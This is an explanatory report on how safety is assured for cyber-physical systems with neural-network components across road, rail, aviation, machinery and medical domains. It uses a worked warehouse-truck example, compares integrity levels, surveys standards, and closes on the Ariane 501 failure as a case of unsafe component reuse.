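# Safety assurance across domains for cyber-physical systems with learned components and real-time control

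## What kind of system is this, and what does it mean to assure one?

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process in a continuing loop. Examples include autopilots, insulin pumps, robot arms and cars with automatic braking. Engineers call the physical thing under control the plant. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, often a neural network that interprets camera images, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Safety assurance means giving other people, such as a regulator or a customer, good grounds to believe that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

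That work goes on separately in each domain, a field of application with its own hazards, standards and regulator. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes "horizontal" standards, which cover a technology wherever it is used (such as IEC 61508 for programmable safety electronics), from "vertical" standards, which belong to one domain. Domains also have their own integrity levels, the grades that set how rigorously a developer must build a safety function. A supplier who sells the same part to two industries may therefore have to argue its safety twice, and the second argument can fail even if the part is unchanged.

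### Once round the control loop

The loop starts at a sensor, such as a camera, which turns the scene into numbers. Learned perception turns those numbers into a description, such as "a person 3 metres ahead, slightly to the left". One image gives a poor idea of motion, so a state estimator combines successive descriptions with other measurements, such as wheel speed, into a running estimate of where things are and how fast they move. A planner or controller uses that estimate to choose a command. An actuator (a brake, a motor, a valve) converts the command into force, which moves the plant and so changes the camera's next image.

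John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, describes the same cycle as sense, understand, decide and act, and places learned parts mostly in the understand and decide stages. Some designs combine these stages. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) cites NVIDIA's DAVE-2, in which a single network mapped front-facing camera images directly to steering commands. The paper describes designs with learning in selected places as more common.

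Errors are worse in a control loop than in ordinary image recognition, where mislabeling a picture in a photo library produces only one wrong label. When a controller acts on a wrong label, it moves the plant somewhere it should not be, and the next image is taken from there.

These are also real-time systems, so an output is correct only if it has the right content and arrives on time. A real-time system doesn't have to be fast. A greenhouse heater with a one-minute deadline is a real-time system if it must never miss that deadline, while a very fast web server that may stall for an unpredictable time is not.

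### A person detector on a warehouse truck

The example here is an invented driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse, and its figures are simple enough to check by hand. The truck has a camera, a neural network trained on images of that warehouse to detect people, and a braking module that stops the truck when a person is in its path. Its maker later offers the detector and braking module as a package for a car, a train, a fixed-wing drone and a walking robot.

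Say it travels at v = 2 metres per second, and its brakes take off a = 2 metres per second every second. Let τ be the delay between the moment the camera takes an image and the moment the brakes bite. The truck covers a distance vτ before it begins to slow and v²/(2a) while slowing, so its stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

With a delay of half a second, d is 1 + 1 = 2 metres, so a person standing 3 metres ahead has a metre to spare. With a delay of one second, d is 3 metres and there is no margin, even if the network draws the same perfect box around the person in both cases.

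A real system of much the same kind has a public safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system for cars on rural roads. It runs only in a simulator, and they insist that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. Radar finds an object ahead and software computes the time to collision. When that time is under four seconds, a neural network must recognise any pedestrian in the part of the camera image where the radar found the object. Another mechanism rejects input that does not resemble the training data. The braking module always brakes at full power.

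Within 80 metres, the network must reach 93% accuracy and locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. Within 50 metres, its miss rate must not exceed 7%. It must process at least 10 images a second, and in 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one. A network could meet the 7% limit and still be too unreliable for the control loop. If it missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, each independently of the rest, only about 96% of sequences would pass (0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.958).

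### Hazards, evidence and the assurance case

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, but whether it does also depends on the environment. Tim Kelly illustrates this distinction in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* with the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. By his approximate figures, the aircraft was 750 metres down a 2,800-metre runway, travelling at 170 knots with no braking. Braking was under way about twelve seconds and 950 metres later, and the aircraft was still travelling at about 70 knots when it reached the end. The hazard was the aircraft moving at 170 knots without braking. The tailwind, standing water and earth wall were part of the environment. On a longer, dry runway, the same hazard might have caused no harm.

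Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and some industries also consider whether a person could step in. Borg and colleagues found two hazards in SMIRK: it might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Either can kill, but the driver can counteract a missed pedestrian by braking and has no chance to respond to ghost braking. The risk rating for missing a pedestrian therefore depends on there being a driver. The warehouse truck has none, so reusing that rating would understate the risk.

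An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, with stated assumptions and supporting evidence such as test results, analyses and records. The international standard for such cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, provides for claims, evidence, inferences linking the two, and context (the scope and assumptions). The standard sets no requirement on the quality of these parts, according to iTeh Standards' summary of it, *Systems and software engineering*, so a case can include them all and still be unconvincing.

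For the truck, a small case might run in three steps:

1. From an image taken at least 3 metres away, the network reports a standing person in the truck's path in at least 999 approaches out of 1,000. The evidence is a trial in the warehouse. The assumption is that future people, clothing and lighting will resemble those in the trial.
2. The brakes bite within half a second of that image. The evidence is a timing analysis, backed by measurements on the truck's computer. The assumption is that no other program competes for that computer.
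3. Once the brakes bite, the truck stops within 1 metre. The evidence is a set of brake tests. The assumption is a dry floor and a load within the rated limit.

The truck therefore stops at least a metre short of a standing person in 999 approaches out of 1,000. That conclusion is a guarantee, a claim about behaviour that rests on a proof, an analysis or a test. An assumption is a condition that must be true of the real system and its surroundings for the guarantee to apply.

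The truck is probably not acceptably safe yet. At 200 approaches a day, one miss in 1,000 means a miss about every five days, and most warehouses would want a second safeguard, such as a laser scanner near the floor. The National Academies' volume concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that designers must allow for this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Hartsell and colleagues agree, and give a reason specific to learning. A training set is finite, so the system may meet situations outside it and produce an unacceptable output without alerting the rest of the system.

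### From the proof to the machine

The calculation that joins the three steps is about numbers on paper. It becomes a fact about a truck only if the truck matches the paper. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this into one formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G), where u = (w, e, m, x)

The sign ⊨ stands for "satisfies", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The formula means that if a model and its offline data satisfy an abstract guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this real system, this environment, this model and these data, then the operational guarantee holds.

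| Symbol | Meaning | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model used at design time | The stopping-distance equation, a delay of at most 0.5 s, and a detector with a fixed miss rate |
| x | Offline artefacts | Training images, trial recordings, brake calibration logs, the trained network |
| Ĝ | Abstract guarantee, about m and x only | In the model, the truck stops at least 1 m short in 999 approaches out of 1,000 |
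| w | The real system | One particular truck, with its own brake pads and camera |
| e | Conditions during operation | Lighting, floor, clothing, network delays, how people behave |
| A | Assumptions, which may concern all four | The real brakes match the model's, and the people in the aisles resemble those in the recordings |
| G | Operational guarantee, about w and e | This truck, in this warehouse, stops at least 1 m short in 999 approaches out of 1,000 |

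Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" is not falsifiable, because no observation would count against it. Their example of a good assumption is "no distribution shift", which means that sensor data in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the system. This assumption involves all four of w, e, m and x, and engineers can test for violations.

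If A is false, G may still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. The truck may still stop in time on a wet floor, for example. The formula also does not show whether the list of assumptions is complete. An engineer who never thought of wet floors will leave out the assumption that the floor is dry and not notice the gap. Logic is little help in finding missing assumptions, which takes knowledge of the machine and the place where it operates.

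The truck's guarantee contains a rate, and for such cases Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities separately:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Ω covers the randomness in a single run, and D covers the randomness in collecting the data. For the truck, α, the tolerated share of failed approaches, is 0.001. If δ is 0.05, the certification procedure may have at most a 5% chance of passing a detector that doesn't meet this target. Even with no failures, a trial would need about 3,000 independent approaches to support that, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Those approaches must come from the conditions the truck will later meet, which is the no-shift assumption again.

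If the same package is put on a car, the model and the data do not change, so "m, x ⊨ Ĝ" is still true and the proof still holds. But w is now a car and e a public road, so A may be false. At 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s² and the same half-second delay, the car needs 35 metres to stop, whereas the trial covered detection at 3 metres. A train travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 metres for the braking alone. A fixed-wing drone needs airspeed to stay up, so it cannot stop in the air and the equation does not describe it. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall on the person it detected. Engineers can write a new model for each machine, but they then need a new proof too.

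Anyone who moves safety work to another domain has to find out which assumptions the original safety argument relied on, and which still hold for the new machine in its new environment.

### Five things people mean by "transfer"

How much of that checking remains depends on what is reused. AMASS, a European research project on certification, separated product-, process- and argument-related reuse, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research projects. Tools and evidence need their own categories because they go wrong in different ways.

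A process is a sequence of activities. One example is AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, which has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence and argument. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK. A process contains no claims about a particular machine, so moving it to another domain cannot make it false, though it may fit that domain badly. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) proposes a common process for several industries but accepts that some steps must depend on the domain.

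An argument pattern is a set of connected claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. Without its numbers, the truck's three-step argument becomes a pattern: detect at this distance, react within this time, stop in this space. This pattern would also work for a car or a train, but not for the drone. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) offers a much broader pattern, for AI systems of varying capability, autonomy and criticality. Guidance often provides both a process and patterns, as SACE does for whole autonomous systems, according to the University of York's *Foundational research pillars*. The danger is that people may copy values from earlier work along with the pattern. SMIRK's 93% came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and its four seconds came from an earlier pedestrian-detection design. Borg and colleagues did check the four seconds against braking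 distances at different car speeds, and a pattern needs that kind of check each time it is reused. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) still lists reuse through patterns as a challenge and calls for trials on more complex cases.

Reusing a tool across domains transfers the means of producing results. Hartsell and colleagues built one toolchain for collecting data, training networks, testing them and assembling the safety case, and applied it to several kinds of machine. This approach is attractive because each machine gets fresh results, but the tool's calculations may not suit every machine. For example, a tool that computes braking distances will also compute one for a fixed-wing drone, even though the drone cannot brake to a stop in flight.

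A component is the part itself, which for the truck means the trained network and the braking module. It contains some of x, because the network's weights were learned from warehouse images. In *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains*, Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues point out that a certified product moved to another domain typically has to be assessed against different standards. They found that researchers had paid this case little attention and that there was no guidance for it.

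A body of evidence is the record of what somebody tested, measured or proved. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design and argument patterns, notes that IEC 61508 and the car industry's ISO 26262 refer to field monitoring as a source of statistics about items for reuse, which is the idea behind the label "proven in use". Ten thousand hours without an incident in a warehouse are good evidence about that truck in that warehouse, but they count for another machine only as far as the assumptions still hold. According to an Eclipse Foundation article on AMASS, changes to a product can mean regenerating the entire body of evidence. Sometimes part of it can be reused. The truck's brake tests on dry concrete are not evidence about the train, but the timing measurements may still be valid if the train carries the same computer and runs nothing else on it.

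## Why do industries assure similar systems so differently?

Safety engineers in different industries agree on more than you would expect from their standards. Tim Kelly and his colleagues at York looked for what the software standards have in common and identified the "4+1" principles. Four are about the software itself, and the other is about how much confidence is enough.

| Principle | On the warehouse truck |
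|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard | Report any person in the truck's path from at least 3 metres away |
| 2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down | Frame rate, image size and choice of training images must still add up to "report any person" |
| 3. Show that the software satisfies them | The trial in the warehouse and the timing analysis |
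| 4. Find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces | Ghost braking, or a crash when several people appear at once |
| +1. Match the confidence in all this to the software's contribution to risk | More evidence for the detector than for the battery display |

Learned components are hard to assure in all of these industries. An engineer can write the requirement "report any person" but cannot write down what a person looks like in pixels, so the training images have to serve as that part of the specification. The National Academies volume concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete.

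Preserving intent is even harder. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, draw on earlier work by Dmitriev and colleagues to explain why this is not possible with a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a great many parameters adjusted in training, and no reviewer can say which of them implement "crouching person".

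To show that software satisfies its requirements, developers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and rail, car and aviation standards all require this. But a neural network's code is a simple run of arithmetic with few branches, so a single random image can exercise most of it. High coverage therefore provides almost no information about whether the network satisfies its requirements.

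A network can also behave hazardously without any faulty line of code for a reviewer to find. The National Academies volume describes a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. The truck's detector could similarly have learned to look for the orange vests that everybody wore during the trial.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the usual practice for the "+1". Hardware engineers count random failures, while software engineers apply more rigorous techniques to meet a higher grade. The software approach works only if people agree which techniques belong to which grade, and for learned components they don't. Thomas and Conrad find no universal set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in rail or any other industry.

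Thomas and Conrad describe a partial remedy, which is to divide the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate, into very small pieces. One piece for the truck might be "loading bay, low sun, person crouching". Engineers can then check that each piece has its own training images and tests. This restores some of the link between requirements and evidence, but it doesn't help with code coverage. Thomas and Conrad expect a network assured this way to reach a level below the integrity grades, or perhaps the lowest grade. Anything higher requires safeguards elsewhere in the system, such as a conventional checker beside the network.

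### Five points of difference

The principles don't specify how much risk is acceptable, who may accept it or what happens when the software fails anyway. Each industry has answered these questions for itself. The table is heavily simplified, and its aviation row describes an airliner.

| Domain | Who bears the risk | Unit of the target | Last line of defence | Approval of a later change | Who signs |
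|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Occupants, and other road users who never chose the car | A grade for each hazardous event | The driver, if there is one | Europe: the authority, if the change affects the approved type. US: the maker, subject to recall | Europe: the approval authority. US: the maker |
| Aviation | Passengers, crew, people below | Probability per flight hour for each failure condition | Trained pilots | The authority, or a design organisation acting under its approval | The authority |
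| Rail (EU) | Passengers, staff, people on or near the track | Hazards per hour, then a grade | Signalling and the train driver | An independent assessor checks any change that the proposer judges significant | The EU rail agency or a national authority |
| Machinery (EU) | Mostly workers | Dangerous failures per hour, then a grade | Guards and emergency stops | Whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties | The maker, with an outside body for some products |
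| Medical devices | The patient, who also hopes to benefit | No common figure: makers weigh risk against benefit | The clinician | A new submission, unless an agreed plan already covers the change | US: the regulator, for most higher-risk devices. EU: the maker, usually with an outside body |

The truck's maker has a fairly easy starting point because the people at risk work on a site that one employer controls. The employer can paint walkways, train staff and close an aisle, and the safety case can rely on those measures. A pedestrian on a public road, however, has had no training and has not agreed to the risk.

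Nobody sits in a drone, so the people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft. European rules therefore classify drone flights by the operation as well as the aircraft. A low-risk flight needs no prior authorisation. A medium-risk flight usually requires the operator to submit a risk assessment, and a high-risk one requires certification closer to that of a crewed aircraft. The same drone with the same detector can therefore need quite different evidence over farmland and over a city.

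In a European factory, the walking robot falls under machinery law, as the truck does, so this is legally the easiest of the four moves. But it may be one of the hardest physically, because an emergency stop can make the robot fall.

### SIL, ASIL and DAL

The integrity grades look alike, since each is a short ladder with the most demanding work at the top. They measure different things.

In IEC 61508, a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the function must reduce risk. Suppose an unprotected machine would injure somebody once in ten years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The safety function can then fail on at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. The standard uses a separate scale for functions that act continuously or more than about once a year.

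| SIL | Rare demands: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Frequent demands or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The truck's rating depends heavily on which column is used. Its detector misses one approach in 1,000, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the "per demand" column. But the truck meets people 200 times in a 20-hour day, or ten times an hour, so it fails to detect someone about once every 100 hours. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is a thousand times worse than the weakest figure allowed for SIL 1.

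The "per demand" column would be the right one for a railway line where somebody strays onto the track once a year. Thomas and Conrad report that the German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% failure probability on demand appropriate for train perception. If the truck's detector performed as well at a train's distances, which is a very big assumption, its failure probability would be a tenth of that target, even though the detector fails badly in its own warehouse. How often demands occur depends on where the machine works, so testing the detector alone cannot reveal it.

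The SIL figures also don't fit a network's mistakes very well. Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate them from random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A network that misses a person in an image will normally miss that person every time it processes the same image. Such a mistake resembles a design fault, which the standard handles through rigorous development, but engineers can measure these mistakes only as a rate.

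ASIL, the automotive grade in ISO 26262, comes from three ratings of a hazardous event:

- Severity runs from S1, light injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1, very rare situations, to E4, situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, through C2, at least 90%, to C3, fewer than 90%.

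Each scale also has a zero class for cases that need no ASIL. For all other cases, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, an assessor might rate that failure S3, E3 and C2, for a total of 8 and ASIL B. With the same detector in a car that has no driver, C2 becomes C3 and the grade rises to ASIL C.

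*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) argues that controllability cannot apply directly to a driverless vehicle because its definition assumes an attentive driver. It proposes instead rating how reliably the vehicle's own fallback reaches a safe condition in the time the hazard allows. The classes run from T0 (a seamless handover) to T3 (no achievable fallback). A manufacturer would have to state the fault and the driving conditions, base the class on the lower confidence bound of the success rate, and report the gap between design and evidence. For example, a vehicle designed to pull onto the hard shoulder has a worse class where the shoulder is blocked. This is a sensible substitute for controllability, but it is still only a proposal, and its thresholds need calibrating for each kind of vehicle.

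Aviation's development assurance level (DAL) starts from a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all braking on landing, which engineers classify by its worst credible effect. The severity classes account for how much a failure adds to the crew's workload, so the pilots are a factor here too, though less visibly than the driver is in ASIL. The figures below are for large aeroplanes. The last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the airborne software standard.

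| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | DAL | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

Regulators apply the probability to the failure condition and assign none to the software. For the software, they accept completion of the objectives instead, because no test campaign could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

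Conversion tables typically pair ASIL D with SIL 3, and some of the hourly figures look close. But the car's ASIL B assumes a driver, so converting it into a SIL for a driverless truck would carry over that assumption. Converting a DAL into a SIL would first require choosing which SIL column to use, which depends on how often the new machine calls on the function.

The label on a part can also understate the risk of the function it serves. In both cars and aircraft, designers may split a top-grade function between two independent units, each at a lower grade. A unit marked ASIL B may be half of an ASIL D function that was safe only because of the other half. A supplier therefore can't soundly reuse the grade alone, but it can reuse records of its work, such as reviews, coverage measurements and fault tests, by comparing them with the new standard clause by clause. ISO 26262 also provides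 for parts developed against assumed requirements, which it calls "safety elements out of context".

### Where learned components stand in late 2026

Road vehicles have the most published guidance. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a network that fails to detect a person in an unfamiliar coat. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds AI-specific material to both. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), its subjects include the quality and coverage of training data, the boundaries and interfaces of AI components, and monitoring in operation.

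ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when an industry can't wait for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is still developing, and ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a February proposal for a separate Part 1 on definitions and concepts. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) judged that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in their attention to data and to the whole life of a system. They published a month before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so their criticism may be partly out of date.

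Aviation has been working on its equivalent since 2019 and has not finished. The work is done by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards. The committee's initial gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. According to Thomas and Conrad, the committee planned to publish the standard meant to fill the gap, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, at the end of 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from that August, gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents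 on use cases and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) should follow in June 2027. Applicants do not yet have a published text to rely on, although EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind.

In March 2024 the European regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its AI concept paper, which gives guidance on "Level 1 and 2" machine learning (*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, 2025). Those levels cover systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, so a drone that acted on its detector without supervision would probably fall outside them. The guidance calls for "learning assurance", a disciplined process for data and training that replaces tracing requirements to code. EASA also oversaw a two-year research project, led by a consortium that included Airbus Protect, to identify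 concrete ways of complying.

Older aviation rules still apply to everything around the network, including the software tools. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. To run a network on a particular accelerator chip, engineers had depended on TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler. TVM transforms the network so many times that the result is difficult to trace back to the original, and the researchers regard it as non-compliant with aviation rules. They wrote a replacement from scratch that produces a readable output after each step. So far they have shown it running a small, classic image network in simulators. If the truck's maker used TVM, its detector could need a new tool chain before its performance from the air was even assessed.

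Rail has the least to offer. EN 50716, the European rail software standard of 2023, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when to use it or how to certify it. European rail law allows three routes to accepting a risk, and Thomas and Conrad find difficulties on all of them:

- An applicant may follow an accepted code of practice, which learned components still lack.
- It may compare the train with a similar system already in service. Driverless metros run on protected track, though, so they are a poor comparison for a main line.
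- It may estimate the risk explicitly. One such analysis arrived at objectives for automated driving functions from SIL 1 up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

Some in the industry would judge obstacle detectors against human train drivers, but nobody knows how well drivers perform. Assuming that they make one error per thousand hours would set a demanding target. But a 2024 study found that even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, because they seldom see the obstacles in time to stop. That figure would set an easy target, and many passengers might not accept a detector that only met it.

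The main change for machinery is a new law, the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which is due to replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components whose "self-evolving behaviour" comes from machine learning. That phrase fits a network that keeps learning better than one whose weights are frozen before delivery. Its interpretation could determine whether the truck's maker may certify the detector without an outside assessor.

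TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, warns that few established procedures can turn AI test results into evidence fit for such an assessment. Through a partner, QuantPi, it offers tests that attach statistical confidence limits to a system's performance without access to its training data. TÜV SÜD sells certification, so it has an interest in the problem it describes, but its diagnosis agrees with the gaps under the 4+1 principles. The tests address only some of those gaps because they cannot check the training data, which is the closest thing a network has to a specification.

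Medical regulators have done the most to provide for changes after release. In the United States, a maker may include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and how it expects them to affect risk. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

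Other industries would like something similar, because makers expect to retrain networks regularly. *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman, 2022) reviewed aviation, shipping, rail, medicine, nuclear power and the military, and found no specific guidance on whether a system may make safety-critical changes to itself within preset limits or whether people must always make them offline. Change plans are one answer for medicine, but a plan for the truck would need demanding tests because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, even fine-tuning alters a network's weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. The maker would have to retest the old abilities as well as test the new one, such as recognising people on ladders.

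### What the separate regimes protect

Many of these differences come from lessons an industry learned, often from people's deaths, rather than from bureaucratic accident. This weakens the case for a single standard.

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition reflects the accident record of airliners and a guess about their complexity, neither of which applies to a warehouse truck. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. The limit also varies within aviation. For the smallest piston aeroplanes, US guidance accepts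 10⁻⁶ for a catastrophic failure and lets software remain at level C, because accidents in such aircraft come mostly from other causes and costly certification could keep useful safety equipment out of the cockpit.

Car makers moved from IEC 61508, the general standard, to ISO 26262, which is derived from it, because IEC 61508 did not fit how cars are designed and produced. IEC 61508 suits an industrial plant with a separate protection system, which engineers install and then validate on site. Cars are mass-produced in the millions, and they use the same brakes for normal driving and emergencies.

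Physical differences matter just as much. A train can usually stop and wait, so rail engineers build equipment whose failure stops the train. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its engineers rely on duplicated systems. An unnecessary stop delays the warehouse by a few seconds, but on a railway it can throw standing passengers to the floor, so Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains. Ballingall and colleagues recommend learning from other industries but warn that not every finding will transfer to the road.

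This defence is strongest for targets, fallbacks and signatures, and much weaker for the treatment of learned components. Requirements cannot be traced to code in a neural network, and its coverage figure is uninformative, whether the network runs in a train or a car. Rail has no special accident history with neural networks to justify its own approach. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) find in *GURU* that documents from nuclear power, aviation and space already make similar demands, including an independent check on every consequential action and a human who can override the system. They concede that these documents, which include the unfinished SAE/EUROCAE standard, do not form a single certification regime. They also work for a company whose product follows this pattern, so their reading calls for some caution.

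The main attempt to share the common part across industries is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements. Part 1 of the new series will set requirements. It covers three uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the German standards body DIN. A network may perform a safety function, as the truck's detector does when it triggers the brakes. A conventional safety function may guard a machine that AI controls, as a laser scanner on the truck would. Or engineers may use AI to design and check a safety function.

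Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is for use alongside the functional safety standards that already apply. A rail engineer, for example, would keep rail's targets and approvals and take only the treatment of AI from Part 1. This is a sensible division of labour, but the series was still in development in autumn 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, had closed on 11 April.

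## What has happened when methods or components were moved to another domain?

Published accounts cover the five kinds of transfer unevenly. Several describe methods that moved between industries, but very few describe parts. The best-documented reuse of a part happened thirty years ago within one industry, when the builders of the Ariane 5 rocket fitted it with a navigation unit from Ariane 4.

### A component and its record: Ariane 501

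On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course on its maiden flight, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the failure to a unit that had worked well on Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The unit, an inertial reference system, uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket points and how it is moving. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

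Before launch, the unit aligns itself by finding the direction of gravity and of north. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running into the flight so that engineers could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons", and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

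One result of the alignment calculation was a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number stayed below the limit with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert. The rest took little more than two seconds:

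1. The standby unit registered an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required for any error of this type.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
3. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The airflow tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

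Engineers had considered this kind of error, found seven variables that might cause it, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the unit's computer, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

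Testing missed the problem for the same reason. The equipment tests covered harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would impose, but they never included Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used a software stand-in for the units. The project had planned to include their real electronics but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

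The shutdown rule mattered as much as the conversion. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, where switching to a spare makes sense, but a design error is also present in the spare.

In terms of Li and colleagues' formula, the old argument was still correct for Ariane 4, but it depended on an assumption about the rocket's motion that was false for Ariane 5. Nobody had recorded that assumption where an outside reviewer would look. The project had reused evidence as well as a component, and the Board saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

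The truck's braking module could contain a similar limit. Suppose it stores speed in centimetres per second as an 8-bit number, which can be at most 255. It could store a truck's speed of 2 m/s as 200, but not a car's speed of 20 m/s, which would be 2,000.

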